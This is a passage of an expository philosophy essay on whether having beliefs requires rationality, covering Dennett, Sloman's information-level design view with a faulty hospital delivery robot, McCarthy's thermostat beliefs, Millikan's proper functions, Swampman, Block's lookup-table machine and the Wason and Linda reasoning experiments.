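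Dub thought little would change if Dennett dropped the assumption of rationality. We would still have good evidence that people are mostly rational, but we would have discovered this rather than assumed it. Similarly, physicists discovered particles with negative charge without needing a rule that every theory must include some.

Dennett replied in the same volume that beliefs are rationally maintained "by definition", just as electrons are negatively charged "by definition". He wrote that we discovered that intelligent animals have a great deal of coherent information that they use to guide their actions appropriately, and that we call this information beliefs. If psychologists found states that worked differently, whether to call those beliefs too would be a question of diplomacy. Dennett comes close to conceding Dub's point about the wrap here. His definition is also fairly easy to satisfy,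 because the lemonade seller has plenty of coherent information and uses most of it appropriately.

Dennett still insisted that the assumption of rationality gives everyday psychology its power. A biologist puzzled by why a bacterium uses so many resources to make a certain molecule can ask what reason nature could have had for making it, and often find the answer, even though natural selection works nothing like a brain. The example supports using the assumption to generate hypotheses. But natural selection doesn't believe anything, so the method's success here can't show that *belief* requires rationality.

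### What survives of the four claims

Stich's examples refute the psychological claim if "rational" means ideally rational. We expect children to get sums wrong and engineers to miss unproved theorems, yet we still attribute beliefs to them. His evidence is his own sense of how people talk, but hardly anyone would disagree about the lemonade stand. Otto leaves room for a weaker claim, that people expect one another to make easy inferences.

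The constitutive claim fares about the same. By the end of the dispute, nobody in it still defended logical closure, and Dennett's final version depends on a definition that scientists are free to change. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, adds that people attribute beliefs by many different standards. Anyone who thinks that interpretation fixes what we believe must therefore either stop treating belief as essentially normative or accept a mixture of norms that changes with the context. Stich's examples do not affect the requirement of some rational connections, which rests on Davidson's argument from content.

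Stich and Dub both offer ways to identify beliefs without assuming ideal rationality, but neither method works from behaviour alone. Stich's interpreter assumes that other people are like her, and Dub's assumes that the simplest successful theory is probably true. So an observer must assume something, and rationality is one of several possible assumptions.

The predictive claim is the most defensible, provided it is a claim about where to start. On Dennett's distant planet, where you don't know how similar the inhabitants are to you, asking what would be sensible for them may be the only way to begin. At the lemonade stand you can do better, because you can allow for the seller getting the change wrong.

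## Sloman: beliefs and desires as parts of an information-processing design

To allow for a lemonade seller's mistakes, you need some idea of how he does his sums. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who moved into AI research, thought we should start with this kind of knowledge. In *Semantics in an intelligent control system*, he argued that beliefs and desires are states of an information-processing system, and that we can understand them by finding out what they do inside it, which is a separate question from whether the system behaves rationally.

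### Why behaviour departs from rationality

Dennett and Newell both explain an agent's actions as if the agent were rational. Sloman objected that this can't account for several ordinary ways of going wrong:

- The design may serve goals other than the agent's own.
- The design may be a poor one, even if every part works.
- The agent may be only partly developed, like a child who can count but can't yet subtract.
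- A part may break.
- Software may do things that surprise the people who wrote it.

He added that much intelligent behaviour depends on learnt rules of thumb that the agent has to apply in a hurry. When a ball rolls into the road, a driver brakes without estimating the probability that a child is running after it, since making the estimate would often leave her too little time to stop.

The first item on the list is the easiest for Dennett to handle. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, suggested that genes may survive only if the animals carrying them sometimes act in ways that aren't rational from their own point of view. For example, a male spider may approach a female who is likely to eat him. But a defender of Dennett can say that the spider wants to mate more than he wants to live, which makes his approach rational. It is harder to find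 a desire that would make sense of behaviour caused by a broken part or a programming error.

Sloman's objection is still too strong, because Dennett switches to the design stance when a rational prediction fails, and Newell's mixed models allow for forgetting and haste. The real disagreement between Sloman and Dennett is about whether you are still describing beliefs and desires after the switch. Dennett thought that nobody could coherently describe an irrational episode in those terms. On Sloman's view, beliefs and desires were already parts of the design, so you can go on describing them.

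Sloman also doubted that there is a single best design to compare an agent with. He called a set of requirements a *niche* and expected most comparisons between designs to reveal trade-offs. A newborn deer can run with the herd, while a newborn human can't crawl but will eventually learn far more. Which is better designed depends on what the animal has to do. This makes it harder to predict behaviour by asking what a well-designed agent would do.

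### Belief-like and desire-like states

In *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), Sloman introduced his account with the thermostat. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms or cools, so its shape carries information about the temperature. The dial stays where you left it. When the room is colder than the dial setting, the thermostat turns the heating on.

The strip's state is belief-like because changes in the room alter it. The dial's state is desire-like because it leads the thermostat to alter the room. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the thermostat behaves sensibly. If the strip has warped, the thermostat may heat a room that is already too hot, but both states still have the same roles.

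Dennett also credits thermostats with beliefs, but because treating them as agents helps us predict them. Sloman was describing two physical parts inside the thermostat. He used "belief-like" instead of "belief" because the strip can only operate a switch, whereas a person can use the belief that the shops shut at six to plan an afternoon, warn a friend or work out why the street is empty.

More complicated control systems have many such states, which can change one another as well as the behaviour they produce. A state may hold a plan the system has adopted and is carrying out, which makes it something like an intention. Sloman described a mind as a control system that can also modify itself. To understand a mind, we need to know its architecture, meaning what its parts do and how they are connected.

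In the 1996 paper, Sloman speculated that the human architecture has three main subsystems. The *reactive* subsystem responds as soon as something triggers it, unless another reaction interferes. It can't represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. Sloman thought insects might have only this subsystem.

The *deliberative* subsystem makes plans and compares them before trying any. If a plan has K steps with N options at each, there are about Nᴷ possible plans. Ten steps with five options each give nearly ten million plans, so an animal that tried each one in turn would be very slow and would probably get killed. Planning needs a temporary memory for the alternatives, and different problems have to share it. Sloman and his colleagues therefore proposed an *attention filter*, which protects urgent, important and difficult thinking from interruption by new motives.

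The third subsystem, *meta-management*, monitors the deliberative one. For example, it might detect that you have spent an hour on a problem you can't solve. Its information may be incomplete or misleading, and Sloman compared the subsystem to the senior management of a large organisation.

On this account, an agent's architecture limits which desires it can have. A purely reactive creature could have a state that drives it towards food, but Sloman thought that only an agent that can monitor and evaluate itself could want to be honest and generous. He admitted that his group's working programs lagged far behind these ideas, so the three subsystems are best treated as a proposal about how minds might work. The distinction between belief-like and desire-like states doesn't depend on that proposal.

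### The information level

A programmer can say that a chess program moved its queen because a bishop was attacking it. Yet the queen is not a physical part of the computer, and the program could run on quite different hardware. Computer scientists call this kind of system a virtual machine, meaning that it runs on physical machinery but has its own parts and causes. Sloman thought that minds were virtual machines too. He cared more about what a mind's larger parts do than about whether it uses explicit symbols or a network of simple connected units.

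He proposed describing such systems at the *information level*, which means stating what information each part holds, where it came from and what the system can do with it, but leaving out the hardware and programming language. For example, you might say that a robot's map records which corridors are open and that its route planner consults the map. You needn't say whether the map is a grid of numbers or a list of names.

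Newell's knowledge level also leaves out the format of the information, but it treats the agent's knowledge as a single body, available for any purpose. The information level keeps the parts separate, so it can describe a robot whose planner can't access something that another part of the robot has recorded. Unlike Newell's symbol level, it doesn't require you to specify the data structures.

Davidson's followers will ask what makes the map *about* corridors. Sloman can point to two causal connections: the robot's sensors change the map when a corridor changes, and the planner uses the map to steer along corridors. He doesn't have to say that either connection is rational. The robot with a misplaced minus sign in its steering code does the opposite of what would be sensible, but the sensor connection is still enough to explain why an engineer would say the map is about obstacles.

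If you cut the connections on both sides, though, we no longer have any reason to call the data a map. So Sloman needs a condition much like the first premise of the argument from content, that a state gets its content from its relations to other things. But he doesn't need the second premise, that those relations have to be rational.

### A delivery robot with two faults

In an invented example, a hospital robot delivers supplies using a program with a map store, a goal queue and an attention filter. The map store records which corridors are open. The goal queue lists the remaining deliveries, most urgent first. While the robot is making a delivery, the filter lets a new message interrupt it only if the message's urgency, on a scale of one to ten, reaches a threshold.

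On Monday, builders close the east corridor. The robot's map still shows it as open, so the robot heads that way to the laboratory, bumps into a barrier and has to go round. Both sides can easily explain this. The robot wanted to reach the laboratory and falsely believed that the east corridor was open, so its choice of route was rational.

But suppose a bug also prevents the robot's bumper from updating the map. The robot tries the east corridor every day and has hit the barrier five times by Friday. According to Dennett, exposure to something is normally enough for an agent to know about it. Someone who wants to interpret the robot as well informed and rational might therefore suppose that it expects the builders to leave each night, or that it likes hitting barriers. An engineer who reads the program needs neither explanation, because she can see that the map hasn't changed since Monday,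 the robot still wants to reach the laboratory, and the fault is in the link between the bumper and the map.

Dennett allows false beliefs that have a special explanation. The faulty link could provide one, but it is an explanation in terms of the robot's design.

The engineers repair the link, but one of them accidentally changes the filter's threshold from 6 to 9 while working on the program. The robot is about to deliver some pillowcases when it receives a message, with an urgency of 8, that an operating theatre needs blood. The robot stores the message and puts the blood at the top of its queue. But the message isn't urgent enough to get through the filter, so the robot delivers the pillowcases first.

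An observer who assumed that the robot was acting rationally might try several explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know that the theatre needs blood | It won't list the blood as a delivery | It lists the blood |
| It thinks the pillowcases are more urgent | It will list the pillowcases first | It lists the blood first |
| It doesn't care about the theatre | It will ignore the theatre even when it is idle | When it is idle, it sets off at once |

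The observer could do better by saying that the robot has a strong desire to finish whatever it has started. This fits all three observations, but the robot drops the pillowcases immediately if a message has an urgency of 9 or 10. The observer then has to add an exception for anything with an urgency of at least 9. With that exception, the observer is describing the filter's setting and calling it a desire. The engineer can change the 9 back to a 6, and the robot will then fetch the blood first, with the same map and goals as before.

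Even a well-set filter will sometimes make the robot do the wrong thing. Suppose that 100 messages arrive each day and that every interruption costs the robot one minute. Only two of the messages matter, and acting late on one of those costs 20 minutes. The daily cost is then:

- with no filter: 100 × 1 = 100 minutes
- with a filter that lets through ten messages, including one of the two that matter: (10 × 1) + (1 × 20) = 30 minutes

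The filter saves the robot more than an hour a day, but once a day it makes the robot continue a trivial job while an important message waits in its queue. There are good reasons to build the robot this way even though it will sometimes act against its own priorities. Sloman suggested that some human limitations may likewise be inevitable consequences of the mechanisms that give us our strengths.

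The example is easier than real cases because we are told at the start what each part is for, whereas nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. An engineer who found the map store without any documentation would probably identify it by noticing that it usually matched the corridors and that the robot usually steered by it. So Davidson's defenders can accept the example, because the robot's states have plenty of sensible connections and only one of them has failed. In this respect the robot somewhat resembles Cherniak's Smith with his match. The example does count against a stricter view, on which we must revise the beliefs or desires we attribute to an agent whenever it does something irrational.

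### The same behaviour from a lookup table

Sloman also argued that two systems can behave identically but process information quite differently. One might work out its responses, while the other looks them up in an enormous table.

Chess provides a real example on a small scale. Computers have worked out the result of every possible position with seven or fewer pieces and stored them all in tables. One program might find a winning move by checking its opponent's possible replies, and another by looking up positions in the tables. If the two programs always make the same moves, you can predict them equally well from the intentional stance. But at the information level, only the first program represents its opponent's possible replies.

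The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, had already applied a similar idea to conversation. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so Block imagined programmers listing all the ones in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When you answer, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

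The machine would reply sensibly to anything you typed, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would have come from one of its programmers. Block compared the machine to a man who seems to be a genius because he can play two grandmasters at once, until you find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason, but his machine is also useful for thinking about belief. Suppose "Aunt Bertha" tells you that her brother lives in Leeds. No single state inside the machine carries this information and affects her later answers. To make her say York instead, the programmers would have to rewrite every conversation that mentions where he lives, whereas in a person, one changed belief would alter all those answers.

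Block accepted that intelligent beings might think differently from humans. If Martians talked and behaved like us, he thought it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked very differently. He claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a list of prewritten conversations, aren't intelligent however good the results are.

A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. The machine can't discuss today's news, and it runs out of things to say after an hour. Block answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the news either, and that the programmers could in principle make a list for a conversation of any fixed length. His second answer is less convincing, because every such list still ends, whereas a person can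 carry on without anyone having written the next reply in advance.

Dennett could accept that Block's machine has beliefs, since the intentional stance predicts its replies well. But few people would want to say that a list of conversations has beliefs.

He could argue instead that nobody could build the machine. Suppose you can choose from 1,000 sentences at every turn, and the programmers write one reply to each. To cover 27 exchanges, they would have to write replies for 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, different conversations, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that really talked this well would have to produce its replies from a much smaller store of information that it could reuse. So its conversation would be excellent evidence that it had something like beliefs.

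This is a good answer to anyone who worries that the people around them might be lookup tables. But on this answer, behaviour is evidence of a certain kind of design, which suggests that the design is what matters. The answer also doesn't apply to the chess tables, because they exist. Dennett could say that a program restricted to chess endgames has hardly any beliefs, as he said about the thermostat, but we still wouldn't know whether the two chess programs have the *same* beliefs.

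### Does "design" bring rationality back?

Someone might object that Sloman has only moved the assumption of rationality elsewhere. If the robot's filter is badly set, it ought to be set some other way, presumably one that helps the robot act rationally.

Design involves standards, but they needn't be standards of rationality. A failing kidney isn't doing its job, but it isn't irrational. Design standards are much closer to standards of rationality for parts that handle information. A map store works well if it is accurate, and a planner works well if it finds ways to achieve the robot's goals, which is a large part of what people mean by rationality. Even so, a part can do its job badly and still be that kind of part, as a failing kidney is still a kidney. Sloman can therefore say that a belief the agent uses badly is still a belief.

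Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, called the intentional stance a subspecies of the design stance. Sloman can still choose one over the other, because the intentional stance adds the assumption that the system is well designed. The engineer didn't make that assumption when she looked for the fault in the filter.

Vermaas and colleagues discuss two philosophers, Jerry Fodor and Matthew Ratcliffe, who thought that a design requires a designer. This would cause no trouble for the robot, because the rational designer would be the engineer, not the robot. But it would be a serious problem for an account of human beliefs. Nobody designed us, and if every design depended on a designer's beliefs, we couldn't use design to explain what beliefs are.

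Vermaas and colleagues answer with their two readings of the design stance, the *teleological design stance*, which involves no designer, and the *intentional designer stance*, which does. Investigators of a gas tank explosion, for example, may take the first stance and say that an electrical switch functioned as a detonator because it gave off a spark, without meaning that anyone designed it to do that.

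In other cases we do need to consider the designer. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as batteries. A rival theory is that they held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. You couldn't arrive at this theory just by asking what the vessels would be good for. Engineers also usually have designers in mind when they talk about functions, so Vermaas and colleagues don't think either stance could replace the other.

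Sloman's account of people needs only the teleological stance, but Vermaas and colleagues' version of that stance creates a new problem for him. Following the philosopher John Searle, they say that the person taking the stance assigns the functions, according to his or her own purposes. A nurse might then say that the robot's map is for delivering medicine, while a burglar says that it is for finding the drug cupboard. If a state's function made it a belief, the robot's beliefs might depend on who was looking at it, which would bring Sloman closer to Dennett than he wanted to be.

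The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker found a similar difficulty with malfunction. She argued that an artefact malfunctions only in relation to what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of animals, the design stance depends on the intentional stance. If it isn't, Dennett can't treat animals and artefacts in the same way, as he wants to. Vermaas and colleagues accept that having two design stances doesn't resolve this dilemma.

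Sloman's best reply is to separate what a state does from how well it does it. The robot's sensors change its map, and the map guides its wheels, whatever the nurse or the burglar wants. These causal facts are enough to make the map belief-like. Purposes matter only when someone judges that the filter's threshold is too high.

This works less well for false beliefs. When the east corridor closes, the engineer says that the robot's map is wrong, rather than a correct map of last week's corridors. She has to assume that the map is supposed to show the corridors as they are now. She can't learn that from causes alone, so Sloman still needs some account of what a state is supposed to do. But her standard is accuracy, and the map can be inaccurate whether the robot reasons well or badly.

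## McCarthy and Millikan: two more accounts based on design

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan would both call the robot's out-of-date map wrong, but for different reasons. McCarthy would look for the set of beliefs that best accounts for the robot's states and behaviour. Millikan would ask what the map is for. She answered such questions about living things by looking at their history. Neither thought a believer has to reason perfectly.

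### The thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that attributing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. Attributing beliefs is easiest when we know how the machine works, but most useful when we don't.

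The thermostat is an easy case. Set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on at 19 and off at 21, and in between it leaves the heating as it is. McCarthy allowed it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But the same three beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

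Ascribing beliefs to a machine becomes more useful when something goes wrong. If a shared computer won't run someone's program, a technician might suppose it believes that it has just run the program, or that the user has no computing time left. The technician can often test these ideas while knowing very little about how the system works inside.

McCarthy also held that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because describing it this way may help someone repair it. This thermostat can't do anything about the cold, so McCarthy was attributing a belief that no longer leads to sensible behaviour.

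### How much rationality McCarthy assumed

McCarthy wrote B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat, you can simply list which state goes with which sentence. He doubted that any such list could define belief for every machine, so he proposed a test for judging the lists:

β(W, M, B)

This says that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. "Good" means that B gives M the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. McCarthy's criteria were deliberately loose:

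- The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others.
- New beliefs mostly follow from old ones or come from observation or communication, and they don't change too fast.
- The beliefs are as consistent as possible.
- If some of the beliefs express goals, the machine's behaviour is "somewhat rational", meaning that it does what it believes will achieve them.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a reason to lie.
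- Sometimes the account includes beliefs about the machine's own beliefs.
- The account uses as few beliefs as it can, which is why stones get none.

These criteria require much less than Dennett's rules. The machine needs to draw only some obvious conclusions, and McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to attribute inconsistent beliefs to machines and people. He also set no minimum standard. The criteria compare one account with another, so the best account of a muddled agent can still describe it as muddled.

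But McCarthy's criteria aren't neutral about rationality, because they favour accounts that make more of the machine's behaviour sensible. Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that a thermostat heats rooms that are already too warm. An observer could make this look rational by saying that the thermostat believes warm rooms are cold. McCarthy's other criteria count against this account, since beliefs should fit what the machine senses. He also preferred an account that covers a whole family of machines, and the usual account works for every other thermostat of the same model. So the criteria probably favour saying that the thermostat knows the room is too hot and has a wiring fault.

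McCarthy gave rationality a larger role in prediction. He imagined robots competing inside the Game of Life and claimed, without proof, that each would have to predict the others by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals. This is a modest version of the predictive claim, because it doesn't require the robots to be good at working out what will achieve their goals.

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy went further and doubted that attributing beliefs always requires attributing goals. For example, an instrument that only records rainfall might have something like beliefs about the rain. If it has no goals, we can't ask whether it acts rationally on those beliefs. McCarthy thought Dennett demanded complete sets of beliefs and desires in order to persuade sceptics, and compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince people that numbers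 are useful. In this comparison, the thermostat would be a 1, or perhaps a 2.

McCarthy also pointed out that we don't always need physics to predict what a malfunctioning system will do. If you notice that an alarm clock runs slow, you can still work out when it will ring. You can likewise predict some human failures from a false belief, or from someone's stubborn pursuit of a minor goal that conflicts with a major one. He suggested that the intentional stance might be an example of the design stance.

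McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, applied this idea to conversation. In his example, a surgeon says "scalpel" to a nurse who already knows what is going on. McCarthy treated the word as complete, rather than as short for a sentence, and asked how it changes the nurse's mental state. To build a robot nurse, he would first decide which mental states would be useful to the robot, and then look for data structures to implement them. An engineer who worked this way would know what the robot's states were for before seeing how it behaved.

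### Too many believers?

The philosopher John Searle thought all this wildly exaggerated what computers can do. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalled that he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the three. If having a belief is that easy, almost anything might seem able to have one.

McCarthy found it hard to attribute beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) wrote that objects produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have a non-trivial interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. He compared finding such an interpretation to solving a coded message. If the message is much longer than the key, you are very unlikely to find a second solution that also makes sense. He expected that a second sensible interpretation would be just as unlikely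 for a reasonably elaborate robot.

The comparison is a good reason not to worry that a complicated robot might have two completely different sets of beliefs. It doesn't help much with the thermostat, which is more like a one-word message.

McCarthy's own criteria suggest something that a thermostat lacks, though Searle's story doesn't. A thermostat has one belief at a time and does no reasoning, so it never has a conclusion to draw or a contradiction to avoid, and it meets the standard of consistency only trivially. McCarthy could agree, since a system with one belief is a minimal case. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to use the word "belief" for such a simple case, and Sloman avoided that by calling the thermostat's state "belief-like".

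### Proper functions

Millikan started from biology. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a collection about her, say the proper functions of our cognitive and linguistic mechanisms unify her work. Roughly, a trait's *proper function* is whatever it did in the past that explains why natural selection kept it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's proper function. A stopped heart still has that function, because its history hasn't changed.

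Millikan applied the same idea to mental states. The function of the mechanisms that form beliefs is to produce states that match the world, and other mechanisms use those states to guide action. A belief's content is, roughly, what has to be true for those actions to succeed in the way they did in the past. A desire's function is to help bring about what is desired. Many beliefs are false and many desires are never fulfilled, but they keep their content, just as the stopped heart keeps its function.

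This provides the standard of correctness that Sloman needed. It also differs from Fodor's causal theory because it depends on how the rest of the system uses a state, not only on what causes it.

### Which stance comes first

Dennett also thought that our minds owe their purposes to natural selection. Nanay (2006) quotes him as saying that our intentionality is "highly derived", in the same way as a robot's. But Dennett thought that we need the intentional stance to understand natural selection itself. Some ground-nesting birds, for example, pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near. There is a good reason for this trick, but the bird couldn't have thought of it. Von Bülow (2014) recounts in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* that Dennett credited the reasoning to Mother Nature, "That is to say: nobody".

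In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan reversed the order and argued that the intentional stance depends on the design stance. She began by asking why we trust predictions from the intentional stance. Why, for example, do we expect an animal that behaved sensibly all morning to behave sensibly in the afternoon? Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it look like the streets around Peter's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. In the same way, Millikan argued, a few sensible actions are evidence of more to come only if something designed the animal to behave sensibly. In real animals, that design comes from natural selection.

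Millikan added that the intentional stance doesn't explain anything without design. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays and Johnny is one of them, you can infer that he was born on a weekday, but you haven't explained why. Likewise, if an animal's actions are generally rational, you can infer that its next action will be rational, but you haven't explained why. Saying that natural selection shaped the animal to be rational does explain it.

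Dennett had already conceded part of this in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), where he agreed that a hypothesis about how a creature evolved or learned supports our trust in such generalisations. The remaining question was whether we can understand natural selection without the intentional stance. Dennett had said that without intentional language we would miss the pattern that lets us make predictions. Millikan replied that biologists need to talk about functions but not about nature's beliefs, because nothing in natural selection resembles a belief or an inference. Von Bülow agrees that Mother Nature's beliefs add nothing to the explanation. They seem to be right, because we can fully explain the spread of the broken-wing trick by saying that it drew predators away from nests, without mentioning what nature believed.

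Millikan's argument from the map shows that we need some reason to expect an animal's sensible behaviour to continue, but the reason doesn't have to be historical. Someone who examined the animal's brain and found working machinery for perceiving and planning would have an equally good reason, without knowing where the machinery came from.

### What happens when beliefs go wrong

Dennett held that there may be no fact about exactly what a self-deceived person believes. Millikan thought that such problems are usually confined to a small part of the mind. When you look through a stereoscope, which shows a different picture to each eye, you seem to see one object. There is no fact about which picture you are seeing, but this doesn't make the rest of what you see or believe any less definite.

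Millikan said much the same about Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In France, Pierre comes to believe that "Londres" is pretty. He then moves to an ugly part of London, doesn't realise that it is the same city, and concludes that London is not pretty. Dennett took Pierre to show that belief talk is too idealised to have an answer in every case. Millikan held that people have mechanisms for keeping track of things like cities, and that Pierre's have failed under unusual conditions, leaving him with two thoughts of one city. His contradiction is no reason to doubt what he believes about anything else.

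Rationality still has a place in Millikan's account. She wrote that rationality "IS something that has been selected for as such", and that an intentional system is by its nature a designed system. She denied that there is one ideal of rationality, since a computer that is smart about chess won't necessarily be smart enough to avoid harmful magnetic fields, but she still connected being an intentional system with being designed for some kind of rational behaviour. This is a milder form of the constitutive claim, since the system's purpose is to be rational, whether or not it succeeds.

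### The frog and the lead pellet

A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. If a lead pellet goes past, the frog snaps at that too. It may have mistaken the pellet for food, or it may have correctly detected a small dark object.

McCarthy (1990) discussed this case in his notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*. He wrote that "you can have it however you like", but that calling the frog a dark-object eater explains less about it than saying that it wants to satisfy its hunger. He thought that the frog's design might settle what its eye detects. If the frog's brain already filters out some of the dark spots that the eye signals, then the eye is a dark-object detector, and the brain's function is to select which objects to eat.

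Millikan held that evolutionary history mostly determines what a signal means. Snapping at dark specks helped a frog's ancestors only when the specks were food, so the signal from the eye to the tongue isn't about specks, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. She accepted that the signal's content is vague, because history may not determine whether it means "fly" or "food".

McCarthy and Millikan both prefer an interpretation that mentions food. McCarthy prefers it because it explains more, while Millikan thinks it would be correct even if nobody wanted an explanation.

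The frog is also a problem for Davidson's argument from content, on which only rational relations can give a state its content. Millikan thought that talk of rationality was no use in a case this inflexible, and that we should probably speak only of reflexes. If she is right about what the signal means, a state can be about food without having any rational relations. But this doesn't make it a *belief* about food, and a follower of Davidson could say that the frog has no beliefs.

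### A duplicate without a history

Davidson supplied the best-known objection to Millikan's account. In 1987 he imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact copy of his body. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to carry on with Davidson's work. But Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account his states have no proper functions and he has no beliefs, even though he is physically identical to Davidson, who did have beliefs.

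Millikan answered with a passage from Dennett about magnets. Dennett wrote that if physicists found something that attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of a normal magnet, they would have more important things to worry about than what to call it. Millikan thought that design is as essential to intentional systems as alignment is to magnets, and that no Swampman will ever appear.

Swampman's improbability doesn't show that he would lack beliefs, though it does mean we needn't prepare to meet him. The comparison with magnets arguably works against Millikan. A magnet's alignment is part of its present structure, so a magnet that formed by accident would still attract iron. Swampman likewise has all of Davidson's present structure and lacks only his past.

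Sloman rejected the demand for a biological history. On his account, Swampman has beliefs if his states function as Davidson's did. McCarthy's criteria give the same result, because they concern a machine's states, surroundings and behaviour, not its origins.

Swampman has no history, though, so Sloman needs another way to explain how one of Swampman's beliefs could be false. Suppose Swampman goes to fetch some keys from a drawer, and the drawer is empty. Perhaps the state that sent him there is false because his plan would have worked only if the keys had been in the drawer. This answer relies on facts about his present design, including his goals and how his states guide his actions. He doesn't have to be good at planning, but he does have to have plans, so the answer wouldn't work for a creature with beliefs but no goals, which McCarthy thought was possible.

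## What human reasoning errors show

Philosophers can stipulate how well the imaginary Swampman reasons, but real people certainly have beliefs and desires, and psychologists have spent more than half a century measuring how badly they sometimes reason. Stephen Stich thought the results showed that belief doesn't require rationality, while the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally irrational.

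### Wason's four cards

In Peter Wason's selection task, you see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing you show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. You have to say which cards you would turn over to find out whether the rule "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other" is true of them.

The correct cards to turn over are the D and the 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, since the rule doesn't say what has to be behind a 3. Most people choose the D alone, or the D and the 3.

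Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a version with circles that only five of 128 university students got right. The experimenters masked half of each card and asked which cards people needed to unmask to test the rule that a card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. Many people said they needed to unmask only the card with a visible circle on the left. The experimenters then had them unmask a card with no circle on the right, which turned out to have one on the left. These people agreed that the card made the rule false but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it.

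People did much better when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp. In one experiment, 22 out of 24 got it right. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments to see how much the kind of rule matters. These are the percentages for the four selections that most studies report, translated into the cards above:

| Kind of rule | D | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
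|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday, such as how people travel to a city | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| About what people may do, such as drink beer | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

The percentages leave out anyone who made a different selection, so the real success rates are lower. Familiar subject matter helps only a little. People do much better when the rule is about what someone may do, but such rules also change the task from finding out whether a rule is true to catching people who break it. Someone who can spot an under-age drinker may still be unable to test a rule about letters and numbers.

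For the abstract task, an observer who assumed that people would choose rationally would be right about one person in five, half as often as an observer who guessed "D and 3".

Some psychologists have defended the usual choices in Wason's card task as a sensible way to gather evidence. If you wanted to know whether all ravens are black, you would look at ravens, not at everything that isn't black. But Wason asked only about the four cards, and the 7 could show that the rule is false for them. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of why people overlook the 7, a number they called embarrassing.

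### Linda the bank teller

If ten people in a room are bank tellers, no more than ten can be bank tellers who are also feminists. In general, the probability of A and B together can't be higher than the probability of B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this rule with a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

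The great majority ranked the longer statement, that Linda is a feminist bank teller, as more probable than the statement that she is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman tested students who knew no statistics, graduate students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science. They also used a second character, Bill, and a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements. The longer statement had the higher average rank in all 12 comparisons. They proposed that people judge how well Linda fits a stereotype, and she resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

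People who see both statements about Linda may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. That can't explain the results of the version in which each person judged only one of the statements. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, reports average ranks in that version of 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. But no individual in that version contradicted himself, so the two versions are more convincing together than either is alone.

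Another of their experiments did not use the word "and". They asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and the median answer was about 13. Other people, asked how many would have "n" as the sixth letter, said about 5, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

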